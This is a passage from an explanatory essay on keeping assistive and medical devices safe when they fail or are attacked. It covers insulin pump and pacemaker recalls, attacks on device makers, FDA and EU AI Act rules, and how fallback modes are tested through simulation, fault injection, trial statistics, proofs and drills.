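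Rationing an aid also takes away help every time, while outages are rare. Suppose a blind man gives up his visual aid one day a week to avoid becoming dependent on it. Counting only twelve waking hours a day, he loses 624 hours of help a year. If the service would otherwise have failed him for five hours that year, about as long as the Be My Eyes outage of October 2025, rationing takes away about 125 times as many hours of help as the outage would.

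Five hours stranded in an unfamiliar street could be worse than many dull days at home, so comparing hours alone isn't enough. But a day without the app reduces the danger of being stranded only if the man spends it practising a skill he would need, such as finding his way with a white cane, and he could practise that with the app in his pocket.

The reply is also weaker against silent errors. Using the app less would expose him to fewer errors, but he would be no better at spotting them. Asking a human helper the questions where a wrong answer would be dangerous protects him and lets him keep using the app for the rest.

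Meng and colleagues mention the "dignity of risk", the principle that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and take reasonable risks. A person who understands that an aid may fail can reasonably choose to depend on it heavily, as most people do with electricity. If a designer deliberately makes the aid less helpful, the person loses that choice.

### Where practice can help

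Practice can offset the effects of reliance when a person has, or can learn, another way to do the task. Few studies have tested the sorting below, so it is based on the nature of each task.

| What the system does | Can practice make up for its loss? | Useful preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates insulin doses | Yes, for users who can do the sums and inject | Rehearsing the backup plan with a clinic |
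| Ventilates someone whose relative is nearby | Yes, for the relative, until help arrives | Drills with a resuscitation bag on a training dummy |
| Finds growths during a colonoscopy | Probably | Unaided sessions with feedback on what the doctor missed |
| Guides a blind person along a street | Partly | Cane training and familiar routes |
| Prompts someone with mild cognitive impairment | Partly, and less as the condition progresses | Simple routines that a carer also knows |
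| Reads print to a blind person | No | A second app or a human reader |
| Ventilates someone who lives alone | No | A second machine that starts by itself |

In the last two rows, limiting reliance only takes away help, so the money and effort should go into a backup. In the other rows, practice rarely requires turning the system off. The wife can use the training dummy while her husband's ventilator keeps running. An insulin user can work out a meal dose on paper before she looks at the pump's suggestion. This takes a minute and doesn't affect her glucose control. If the two numbers differ widely, either she needs more practice or the pump has a problem, and she still has time to ask the clinic.

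## Whether a fallback survives sabotage

Working out an insulin dose on paper can expose a random fault in a pump, but it is a weaker check against an attacker, who can choose false numbers that look reasonable. Most safety designs assume that two faults rarely coincide and that a serious fault leaves some sign. Neither assumption holds when someone causes the faults on purpose.

A checksum, for example, is a short number that a device calculates from the contents of a message and sends with it. The receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the numbers match. With a 16-bit checksum, only about one in 65,536 randomly garbled messages still matches. But someone who alters a message on purpose can recalculate the checksum so that it matches. The FDA therefore tells manufacturers, in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), not to rely on such checks for security.

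An attacker can also make a rare software bug occur often. Suppose that one glucose reading in a million makes an insulin pump miscalculate. At one reading every five minutes, a user would encounter the bug about once in nine and a half years, and the manufacturer might reasonably accept that risk. But an attacker who could supply the bad reading could trigger the bug repeatedly all night. The FDA asks manufacturers to reassess known bugs with such attacks in mind.

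### How an attack defeats a fallback

Attackers can disable the main system and its backup together if both depend on the same password, update server or network. That shared part may rarely fail by accident, but an attacker will look for it. An attack can also affect many patients at once. The FDA gives the example of bedside monitors that restart together, leaving too few staff to watch every patient.

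False readings can stop the fallback from starting. Cryptography can prove that a reading came from the right sensor and that nobody changed it on the way, but the FDA points out that it doesn't prove the reading is valid. If someone has tampered with the sensor, its false readings will still pass the cryptographic check. A range check would reject a glucose reading of 2,000 mg/dL but accept 140 when the true level is 60. The Simplex switching rule has the same weakness, because it guarantees safety only while errors stay within the limits its designers allowed for.

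An attacker may also trigger the fallback because the fallback treats the patient less well or has weaker security. Blocking messages is generally easier than forging them, so designers should assume that an attacker can force a device into its fallback mode and keep it there. This hardly matters if the fallback is deciding at random whether to send a toothbrushing reminder. For an insulin pump, it means hours or days at a preset rate, which many users can manage with a fingerstick meter. It would be much worse for a device like the Accolade pacemakers, whose Safety Mode endangered some patients and ended only with surgery. The cause in that case was a battery fault, not an attack.

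### The pacemaker and insulin pump recalls

In August 2017, US authorities warned of flaws that the security company MedSec had identified in several Abbott pacemakers. Someone within radio range could get past the authentication and change a pacemaker's settings. The pacemakers also accepted unlimited wake-up commands, which could run down the battery. An attack would have needed a high level of skill, according to *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

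Abbott wrote new software that limited the commands the pacemakers would accept by radio. *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, iData Research's reprint of the FDA's notice, explains that this counted as a corrective recall. Patients kept their pacemakers and had them updated at a clinic, which took about three minutes. The American Hospital Association (2017) reported that 465,000 affected devices had been implanted in the US, with no known reports of harm.

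CISA warned that the update itself could erase a pacemaker's settings, put the device into its backup mode or stop it working. Abbott's advisers suggested that patients who depend on pacing consider having the update where staff could pace the heart temporarily and replace the device. At a hypothetical failure rate of one in 50,000, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would have disabled about nine to prevent an attack that had no known victims. The update was still worth offering, because one successful attacker could harm many people, whereas a prepared clinic can deal with a failed update. But it made sense for doctors to discuss it at each patient's next scheduled visit rather than call everyone in at once.

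Medtronic's older MiniMed insulin pumps had a similar flaw. The FDA warned in *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to a pump and make it deliver too much insulin or none. Medtronic could not update these pumps, so it offered replacements to an estimated 4,000 US patients, according to the American Hospital Association (2019). The FDA knew of no harm in this case either.

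While they waited, users were supposed to keep the pump within their control, watch their glucose and immediately cancel any dose they had not requested, none of which helps someone who is asleep. The FDA also told them not to share the pump's serial number. It now places that responsibility on manufacturers, advising them not to build security keys from serial numbers because patients may disclose the numbers when asking for help.

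Old pumps can also stay in use for years. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT723K Insulin Pump* (2020), a database record for one model, shows that Medtronic contacted customers again in January 2023, three and a half years after the first warning. The record lists the recall as still open and rates it Class II, the middle of the FDA's three severity classes. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin Pumps for Potential Cybersecurity Risks* calls it Class I, the most serious, but the FDA's record is the better source for that model.

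### Attacks on device makers

More recent attackers have caused disruption without touching a patient's device. On March 11, 2026, a pro-Iranian group attacked Stryker, a large US medical device manufacturer, and claimed to have wiped 200,000 devices, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Fight Comes to Our Shores* (2026). Experts cited in Healthcare Innovation's *Cyberattack on Stryker Highlights Geopolitical Tensions and Security Risks* thought the attackers had probably used built-in features of Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage their staff's computers. If so, the attackers could wipe many devices at once through the company's own management tool, and a backup computer is poor protection if the same administrator account can erase it.

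Stryker also makes LIFEPAK defibrillators, which the company said in *Customer Updates* (2026) work completely independently of its network and were unaffected. But Healthcare Innovation quotes a CNN report that the attack apparently disrupted Lifenet, which emergency crews use to send patient data to hospitals. If both accounts are right, this was graceful degradation, because a crew could still shock a patient's heart, although the hospital might get less warning of the patient's condition.

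Stryker acknowledged in *A Message To Our Customers* (2026) that shipping delays had postponed some surgeries that needed personalised implants. The company was fully operational again by April 10, about a month after the attack (Whooley, 2026, *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack*).

In August, a cyberattack stopped Boston Scientific, which makes the Accolade pacemakers, from processing and shipping orders normally (Kovacs, 2026, in *Cyberattack Causes Global Disruption at Boston Scientific*). Its plants and distribution centres had to shut down, and it did not fully recover until about September 11 (Zipp, 2026, in *Boston Scientific fully restores operations after cyberattack*). These reports cover the company's business and do not describe harm to patients. But a patient whose pacemaker is in Safety Mode needs a replacement, so a hospital with no suitable device in stock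 could have faced a dangerous delay. Hospitals could keep spares from a second manufacturer for such patients, though some may expire unused.

These may not be isolated cases. In early September, the Thai news site posttoday (2026) counted attacks on at least ten medical technology companies that year.

Neither the Stryker nor the Boston Scientific reports describe an attack on a clinical AI tool, but such a tool would stop if the computers it runs on did. Attackers may also be able to cause a silent failure in a learned model without breaking into its software, by altering the images or documents it reads so that its output changes.

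### What the defences cost

The best defence against an attack on a network is a local mode that works without a connection. The FDA recommends that manufacturers specify how well each part of a system can work alone when communications fail, including during long outages. In local mode, the user loses remote monitoring, alerts to relatives and any AI model too large to run on the device. For most systems that people rely on, a local mode is worth these losses, provided that the device tells the user which functions have stopped.

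Dose limits fixed in hardware still hold if an attacker controls the software, but a limit tight enough to guarantee safety can make ordinary treatment impossible. In the earlier simplified insulin example, each extra unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. A user at 120 mg/dL can take only 1.25 extra units before reaching 70, the lowest safe level, but a large meal may need eight units.

The pump could cap automatic extra doses at 1.25 units until the previous insulin wears off, and require the user to press a physical button for anything larger. The FDA recommends such a physical action where a forged command could do harm. The cap would make the pump correct less well for a meal that the user forgot to enter. It would also be too high for a user whose glucose started at 90, and it would do nothing against an attacker who stopped the insulin. A fixed minimum dose would prevent that, but it would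 endanger anyone whose glucose was already low.

A backup with a different design is harder to disable along with the main system, but it gives attackers a second target. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each of two systems. The chance of breaking into both is 1%, but the chance of breaking into at least one is 19%, compared with 10% for a single system. If either system can dose the patient at any time, the backup makes a dangerous overdose more likely. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the backup no radio and connecting it to the pump's motor only when the main controller is off. The manufacturer also has to pay for two designs and keep both secure.

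Signed updates let a device check that new software came from its manufacturer. The FDA also advises manufacturers to block a return to older versions, because attackers can exploit security flaws that a later version fixed. This advice conflicts with the earlier suggestion that a clinic keep its local copy of an AI tool one version behind in case of a bad update. The clinic could keep the older copy disconnected from any network and start it only in an outage. For devices, the FDA suggests that manufacturers could authorise a downgrade in exceptional cases by signing a special request.

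Offline copies of records and settings survive an attack on the network, but they go out of date and may already contain the attacker's changes. If a hospital keeps daily copies for 14 days and discovers a break-in 20 days after it happened, every copy dates from after the break-in. The hospital also needs some much older copies, and staff need to practise restoring them.

### When to trust a restored system

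After a power cut, staff can usually trust a system that passes its normal checks. After an attack, it may appear to work while still containing the attacker's changes. A hospital could require all of the following before it relies on the system again:

- Staff have found and closed the way in.
- They have reinstalled the software from a signed copy instead of trying to clean the infected one.
- They have compared each patient's settings with an offline or paper record.
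- The system has run alongside manual work for a fixed number of cases without a dangerous disagreement.
- A named person has approved its return and can switch it off again.

The FDA recommends that an authorised user be able to restore a device's trusted default settings. This helps, but the defaults may not suit the patient, so the third check is still needed.

The trial period can be long. If an AI tool reads 300 scans without a dangerous error, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. A clinic that reads 40 scans a day would need seven and a half days to read that many. The 1% figure assumes that errors occur at random, but an attacker's change might affect only certain patients or begin on a certain date. The trial therefore can't replace a clean reinstallation. A patient who needs a ventilator can't wait a week for a trial, so the hospital should provide a different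 machine and examine the suspect one later.

### The emergency doctor

Strong authentication that keeps strangers out of an implant usually keeps out emergency doctors too. Suppose a man with an implanted heart device collapses abroad and a doctor needs to change its settings at once. If only his own clinic can unlock the device, and the clinic is closed, he could die because the authentication blocks the doctor.

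Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 1,000 of the 465,000 patients needs urgent changes at an unfamiliar hospital each year, and that the lock causes a harmful delay in 1% of those cases. The lock would then harm about five patients a year. An attacker could harm many more, so this doesn't justify leaving the devices unlocked, but manufacturers should also count the people harmed by the lock.

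A single emergency password for all hospitals would be a bad solution because one leak would expose every patient. The FDA advises against passwords that are the same on every device. Requiring physical closeness is better. The FDA gives the example of a programming device that gets extra privileges through a very short-range signal, which a distant radio cannot imitate. An emergency doctor can hold the programming device against the patient's chest.

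But requiring physical closeness doesn't protect a patient from an abusive partner, so emergency access should allow only a few changes that are unlikely to do harm, and the device should record each one and notify the patient's clinic. An external device can have a stricter lock as long as anyone can disconnect it, because a doctor can remove an insulin pump and inject insulin, or replace a ventilator with a resuscitation bag.

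### Patches that cause outages

A rushed security patch can disable the system it should protect. In November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several US government agencies within a week. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that an attack had caused the outages or that they were linked. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), drew an indirect connection to AI, because AI tools are finding more security holes and organisations are racing to release patches that can cause failures.

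The clearest example was an outage at the National Security Agency. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after the agency patched flaws in PHP, a programming language used for many websites. The agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, so a bad fix can also go unnoticed for months. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds the outages more frightening because they were not attacks.

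Delaying a patch is also dangerous. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that hackers are using AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. Once a manufacturer publishes a patch, every device without it becomes easier to attack.

A common compromise is to install the patch in stages. If a hospital with 1,000 infusion pumps patches 20 spare ones first, a patch that breaks every pump will disable only those 20. But if the patch breaks one pump in 200, there is a 90% chance that all 20 will work and the hospital will go on to patch the other 980. It still needs spare pumps at that stage, because staged installation protects well against disasters like the CrowdStrike update but poorly against rare faults.

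If the pumps have a local mode that works safely without the network, the hospital can disconnect them to block remote attacks while it tests the patch. The hospital should also avoid patching the main system and its backup on the same day.

### What US law requires

Section 524B of the US device law has applied since March 29, 2023 to manufacturers seeking permission to sell a "cyber device", which is a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to an attack. The FDA reads this definition broadly, so even a USB port can count as a way to connect to the internet. Its February 2026 guidance also covers devices that use AI or cloud services, though most of the guidance is only advice.

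| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| A plan to find, disclose and fix security holes after the device goes on sale | Required |
| Patches on a regular, justified schedule, and as soon as possible for critical holes that could cause uncontrolled risks | Required |
| Processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure | Required |
| A list of the device's software components | Required |
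| Protection of critical functions even after an attacker has partly broken in | Recommended |
| A way for an authorised user to restore trusted settings | Recommended |
| A stated level of independent function when communications fail | Recommended |

The law therefore requires manufacturers to fix security holes but does not explicitly require a fallback that works during an attack. Manufacturers still have some reason to follow the recommendations, because the FDA treats a device's availability as a security objective and can refuse to clear a device that is inadequately protected.

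A larger gap is in what Section 524B covers. It applies when a manufacturer submits an application, so it doesn't reach a device cleared before March 2023 unless the manufacturer seeks approval for a change. It would not have covered the old MiniMed pumps. It also wouldn't cover a companion chatbot or a blind person's camera app if the maker doesn't sell it as a medical device, even when the user depends on it every day.

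## How a fallback can be verified

Whether or not the law requires a fallback, a manufacturer that offers one has to show that it works. This takes evidence for four claims:

- The device detects the fault.
- It switches to the fallback before harm begins.
- The fallback keeps the user safe for as long as the manufacturer says it will.
- The people involved do their part.

The user may come to harm if any one of these is false, so the chance that everything works is a product:

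P = d × s × m × h

Here d is the chance that the device detects the fault, and s, m and h are the chances that the switch, the fallback mode and the human response each succeed once the earlier steps have. With invented values of 99%, 99.9%, 98% and 90%, P is about 87%. Perfecting the switch would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to P, while getting the human response to succeed 99% of the time would raise it to 96%. Engineers may still be tempted to spend most of their effort on the switch because it is the easiest part to test.

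The FDA distinguishes verification, which shows that a device meets its specification, from validation, which shows that the specification meets users' needs. A fallback needs both. The Accolade pacemakers entered Safety Mode as specified, but the mode still endangered some patients.

### Simulated patients

A simulated patient is a set of equations that predicts how a body responds to treatment. The FDA accepts that manufacturers may not be able to test every relevant situation on people or animals, and it allows simulation to supplement or sometimes replace those tests. A computer can also simulate the sensor, the algorithm and the pump, so testers can make any of them fail without putting a patient at risk.

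Suppose a manufacturer claims that its insulin pump's preset rate is safe for eight hours. The testers assume that the user has programmed a rate 0.1 units an hour too high and that her glucose is 110 mg/dL when the sensor fails. They also assume, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the insulin acts at once and nothing else affects her glucose. If each unit lowers her glucose by k mg/dL, her glucose reaches the limit of 70 mg/dL after (110 − 70) / (0.1 × k) hours.

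| Fall in glucose per unit (k) | Glucose after 8 hours | Time until it reaches 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mg/dL | 94 | 20 hours |
| 40 mg/dL | 78 | 10 hours |
| 60 mg/dL | 62 | 6.7 hours |
| 80 mg/dL | 46 | 5 hours |

The claim is true for the first two patients and false for the others. A test on one average patient, with a k of 40, would have missed the problem. The manufacturer could reduce the claimed time to less than five hours or have the pump deliver slightly less than the programmed rate, which would leave some other users with high glucose.

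The FDA recommends testing the worst conditions that a manufacturer can foresee, and suggests checking that the device meets its specification across all combinations of adjustable settings. Ten settings with five values each have nearly 9.8 million combinations. A computer that simulates one night per second could try them all in 113 days, or in just over a day with 100 processors, while a clinical trial could test only a small fraction of them.

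The main weakness of testing in simulation is the patient model. A pump tuned on one simulated patient will do well when tested on the same one, so manufacturers generally use a different and often more detailed model for the evaluation. The FDA also recommends checking the model's predictions against data that weren't used to build it. If the data come from animals, the manufacturer has to assess whether they predict the human response. Even a well-checked model can't reveal a hazard it doesn't include, such as a user rolling onto the tubing in her sleep.

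### Real hardware and deliberate faults

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real device to a simulated patient. In a test of a ventilator, for example, instruments measure the air it delivers, a computer calculates how the patient's lungs would respond, and a signal generator imitates the pressure the ventilator's sensor would read. Because the ventilator runs in real time, the test can expose slow valves, delayed messages and other faults that a virtual test may miss.

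The test equipment can distort the result. If a ventilator has five seconds to switch to its backup blower and does so in 4.8, instruments that take half a second to register the airflow will show 5.3 seconds, and the ventilator will wrongly fail the test. Instruments that smooth out brief dips could hide a real gap in the airflow. The FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers measure the delays and accuracy of the equipment and allow for them.

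In fault injection, testers break something on purpose and watch what the device does. The FDA suggests testing with functional disturbances, such as a noisy sensor or a failed actuator, and clinical ones, such as another drug that changes how the patient responds. The table below shows how this might work for an insulin pump.

| Injected fault | What the pump should do | What the test could miss |
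|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the sensor | Sound an alarm and change to the preset rate on time | A sensor that drifts slowly |
| Freeze the reading at 140 mg/dL | Notice that the reading never varies | A false reading that varies naturally |
| Block the tube | Detect the rise in pressure | A leak, which doesn't raise the pressure |
| Crash the processor during a dose | Restart without repeating the dose | A crash at a different moment |
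| Drain the battery | Warn the user hours ahead and keep all settings | An old battery that fails suddenly |

The timing of a fault can matter as much as its type. A pump might recover from a crash at the end of a dose but repeat the whole dose after a crash halfway through, so testers should trigger a crash at every step of the program. They should also combine faults likely to occur together, such as a power cut and a lost network connection.

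Fault injection is probably the most informative test of detection and switching, but testers inject only the faults they think of. The results also don't show how often each fault will occur in ordinary use.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a fallback works in all n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

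(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is slightly too high when n is small.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a fallback fails less than once in a thousand uses. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700. If the manufacturer fixes the bug that caused the failure, it should restart the count from zero, because the earlier trials tested different software.

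If each trial lasts an eight-hour night and runs in real time, 3,000 trials would take 1,000 days on a single test bench. Even a failure rate of one in a thousand may be too high. If 100,000 people each need the fallback ten times a year, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a year. Many would do no harm in an insulin pump, but most would be emergencies in a ventilator for people who cannot breathe unaided.

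The trials also have to be independent. If a manufacturer tests 30 simulated patients 100 times each without a failure, the 3,000 runs still cover only 30 patients. The fallback could be unsafe for nearly one patient in ten, and repeating the tests on the same 30 would never reveal it.

### What a proof can add

A test checks some cases, whereas a formal proof covers every case in a mathematical model of the device. One method is model checking, in which a program works through every state the model can reach. Another is theorem proving, in which a person or an AI writes a logical argument and a computer checks each step. Researchers often try these methods on pacemakers and insulin pumps, because the devices' central rules are short and a mistake could kill a patient.

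A simplified pacemaker has a timer, t, that counts the milliseconds since the last heartbeat or pulse. Every millisecond, the pacemaker either senses a heartbeat and resets t to 0, or adds 1 to t. If t reaches 1,000, it sends a pulse and resets t to 0.

The proof must show that t never exceeds 1,000. This is true at the start, when t is 0. If t is at most 999 before a step, it is at most 1,000 afterwards, and if it reaches 1,000, it returns to 0 before the next step. By induction, t never exceeds 1,000. The proof covers every possible sequence of heartbeats, which no number of trials could do.

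The patient's safety depends on more than the timer. To conclude that the heart never goes more than a second without a beat, we also have to assume that:

- every signal the pacemaker senses as a heartbeat really is one
- the clock runs at the right speed
- the battery can deliver the pulse
- the pulse makes the heart contract

If the pacemaker mistakes signals from the chest muscles for heartbeats, as Safety Mode could, t keeps returning to 0 and the patient faints, even though the proof is correct.

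Proofs about insulin pumps have the same limits. A manufacturer could prove that its pump always orders the preset rate after 20 minutes without a valid reading. The proof would not show that insulin reaches the body, because the tube may be blocked, or that the preset rate suits a user with a fever. The Simplex switching rule's guarantee likewise depends on the set of recoverable states being correct.

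Manufacturers can also analyse a closed loop mathematically without proving anything about its software. The gain margin, for instance, measures how much more strongly the patient could respond than the model predicts before the treatment starts to swing out of control. A gain margin of 2 allows a response up to twice as strong. The measure applies to linear systems, in which doubling the dose doubles the effect, but human bodies are only roughly linear. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain why such a method fits their device and how fallback modes protect the patient when the method's simplifications don't hold.

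The main objection to formal proof used to be that specialists could spend years on one small system. AI models can now write many of these proofs, and a computer can check them, so nobody has to trust the model. That weakens the case for relying on tests alone, at least for a fallback with a short program. People still have to choose the right properties to prove and find out whether the proof's assumptions are true, which still requires hardware tests and patient data.

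### Testing the people

If a device's instructions tell the user to recognise a danger and intervene, the FDA wants test results, not just a warning in the manual, to show that relying on the user controls the risk adequately.

Usability tests usually take place in a simulated setting, where a device can fail without hurting anyone. Participants should receive the same training as real users. If a manufacturer coaches them for a day, it will learn little about how well a relative could use the device after twenty minutes of training at the hospital. The FDA also recommends surveys after the test to look for complacency and automation bias. For some devices, it suggests testing in real use, since mistakes caused by automation can be hard to predict in a laboratory.

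If a ventilator manufacturer asks 15 relatives to respond to an alarm and all of them connect a resuscitation bag in time, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 18%. Usability tests of this size are good at finding a confusing screen or a connector that people put on backwards, but they cannot show that failures are rare. The participants are also awake and expecting something to happen.

An unannounced drill resembles a real failure more closely than a scheduled one. The family of a man on a ventilator could agree to one drill a month without being told which night. His ventilator keeps running while a separate alarm sounds and his wife has to ventilate a training dummy. Someone records the time from the alarm to the first effective breath she delivers.

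The slowest responses matter more than the average. If nine drills take 133 seconds each and a tenth takes 300, the average is about 150 seconds, well within the assumed four minutes before harm, but her husband would have been injured if the tenth had been a real failure.

A hospital could run a similar drill on an AI triage tool by hiding its output from the ward for an hour. A senior nurse in another room could keep watching the output and step in if staff missed a patient in danger. The drill takes staff time and would be irresponsible on a night when the ward is short of nurses, which is also when a real outage would be hardest to manage. The hospital could test its staffing plan for those nights on paper instead.

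Too many drills can also teach people to assume that an alarm is probably another drill, and waking a carer every week may do more harm than it prevents. The FDA suggests using training sessions to let people experience failed automation, missing alerts and their own complacency. These sessions are gentler than an unannounced drill at night and could come first.

### Backups with hidden faults

A backup that passed every test in the factory can fail later without anyone noticing. If hidden faults develop at a rate r and somebody tests the backup at intervals of T, each fault stays hidden for half an interval on average. The fraction of time for which the backup is unavailable is therefore about:

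r × T / 2

This assumes that r × T is small, that the test finds every fault, and that repairs are immediate. With r = 0.1 a year, or one fault every ten years on average, the results are:

| Time between tests | Share of time the backup is unavailable |
|---|---|
| One year | 5% |
| One month | 0.4% |
| One day | 0.014% |

If the main system fails twice a year for ten years, the user needs the backup 20 times. If the backup is tested yearly, we would expect it not to be working on one of those occasions. With monthly tests, the chance of it not working on at least one of them is about 8%.

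Frequent tests help less when they miss some faults. Suppose a ventilator battery has a monthly self-test that finds 80% of faults, and only a full discharge at the yearly service finds the rest. The battery is then unavailable for about 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.3% of the time, about three times the 0.4% expected if the monthly test found every fault. Testing weekly would improve this only slightly, because most of the unavailable time comes from faults that the self-test can't detect. A better self-test would help more, such as one that runs the ventilator on its battery for ten minutes. Full discharges every month would find more faults but wear out the battery sooner.

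The same formula applies to simpler backups. Someone may borrow the resuscitation bag and forget to return it, or the insulin in an emergency pen may expire. A monthly drill that uses the real cupboard and phone numbers would find these faults too.

### What machine learning changes

Testing and proof both require a specification, and a learned model often doesn't have a complete one. A manufacturer can state in a sentence what a preset insulin rate should do, but nobody can list every arrangement of vehicles, shadows and roadworks in which an app should tell a blind user that a road is clear. Testers can only collect examples, which may not represent the streets where people will use the app.

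Learned models can also produce errors that look like normal output. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) applies a standard risk analysis to an AI tool that helps doctors read scans. The method scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores. A detection score of 1 means staff catch the failure at least 99% of the time, and a score of 10 means they catch it at most 20% of the time.

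| Failure | Occurrence | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fails | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Model receives unsuitable input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Model is unreliable | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

A broken computer may delay treatment, but the failure is obvious. A missed tumour is harder to notice because the model still produces a tidy report. If a second reader checked the scans and lowered the detection score from 10 to 5, this would halve the product of the scores to 120.

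Mercolli and colleagues chose the scores to illustrate the method and did not measure them. The scores are also rankings, so a product of 240 doesn't mean 48 times the risk of a product of 5. But the ordering is convincing. Their argument that a hospital should check its whole clinical process rather than the software alone is convincing too. They also want suppliers to disclose how they tested a model's reliability, because a hospital without this information has to assume the worst.

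Automatic monitors can look for wrong answers, but when errors are rare, many of their flags can be false alarms. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are wrong, and that a monitor flags 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags nine wrong ones and about 50 right ones. If every flag starts the fallback, the user loses the main function about 59 times, and only nine of those interruptions are justified.

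Updates also make verification harder, because 3,000 trials without a failure on last month's model are weak evidence about this month's. A company that builds an app on another company's model may not know that the model has changed. For closed-loop devices, the FDA recommends that manufacturers have a process for detecting when a supplier changes a component and checking that the device still meets its specification.

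The ARC-2 proposal by Eide and Holt would compare a robot's current behaviour with the range of behaviour it was certified for. If the robot has changed too much, it would lose some of its permissions. If its surroundings have changed, it would need a new certification, because the old tests no longer apply. A care robot tested in a hospital might work exactly as before in a cluttered flat and still be unsafe there.

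Eide and Holt also want to judge robots by their worst confirmed behaviour instead of their average. They treat a robot that averages 0.85 out of 1 but once fell to 0.20 as a different kind of risk from one that always scores 0.60. Any confirmed failure would become a compulsory part of the next certification test. These are sensible rules for a robot that people rely on, but Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can directly measure how far a robot has moved overall from its certified behaviour. Monitors have to use indirect signs and may miss the change that matters.

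These difficulties are a strong reason to give a learned system a simple, fixed fallback. A pump's preset rate has a complete specification and few states, so testers can try nearly all of them and a computer can check a proof that the fallback meets its specification. The fallback also stays the same when the manufacturer updates the learned model, so evidence about it can build up over years.

An update can invalidate some of that evidence. Suppose a new version of the dosing algorithm gives larger corrections. When its sensor fails, the user may have more insulin still working in her body than she would have had under the old version. The preset rate hasn't changed, but it now takes over when she is in more danger. The manufacturer therefore needs to repeat the tests of the switch, and of the conditions in which it happens, after every update. Detection remains the hardest of the four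 claims to establish, however simple the fallback is.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. An insulin pump that runs only on fixed formulas probably falls outside the Act, and medical device law covers it instead.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current rule on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can monitor it, override it and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article does not define a safe state. For a ventilator, the only sensible reading is that the machine must keep delivering air if the AI halts.

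The European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Their makers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is optional. Recital 75, an explanatory passage reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation. That is poor guidance for a ventilator, which has to keep running.

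Article 15 also requires the instructions to state how accurate the system is. It does not require them to state how long a fallback is safe or how quickly a person must respond, although a user would need both figures to plan for a failure.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms that the later date covers medical devices. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amending law that set these dates took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU)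 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes.

The amending law also narrows what counts as a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI intended only for user assistance or convenience does not count, and the provider decides what the system is intended for. A maker could therefore describe a navigation feature as user assistance even though blind people rely on it to cross roads. US cybersecurity law has a similar gap because it also depends heavily on how the maker presents its product.

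The rules for medical AI may change again before 2028. The Commission can already limit some duties under the AI Act where product law gives equal protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make medical device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on the reform. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could put patients at risk. Its members earn money from such tests, but the concern is reasonable if device law ends up without equally clear rules on stopping systems and on resilience.

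### Learning from failures in use

Once a device is on sale, its users will encounter situations that nobody tested. If 50,000 people have insulin pumps that each enter a fallback mode once a month, the manufacturer can learn from 600,000 real cases a year. The logs would show how often the pumps switched to the fallback on time and how long people took to respond. Somebody has to notice and report silent failures, because the logs would not show them.

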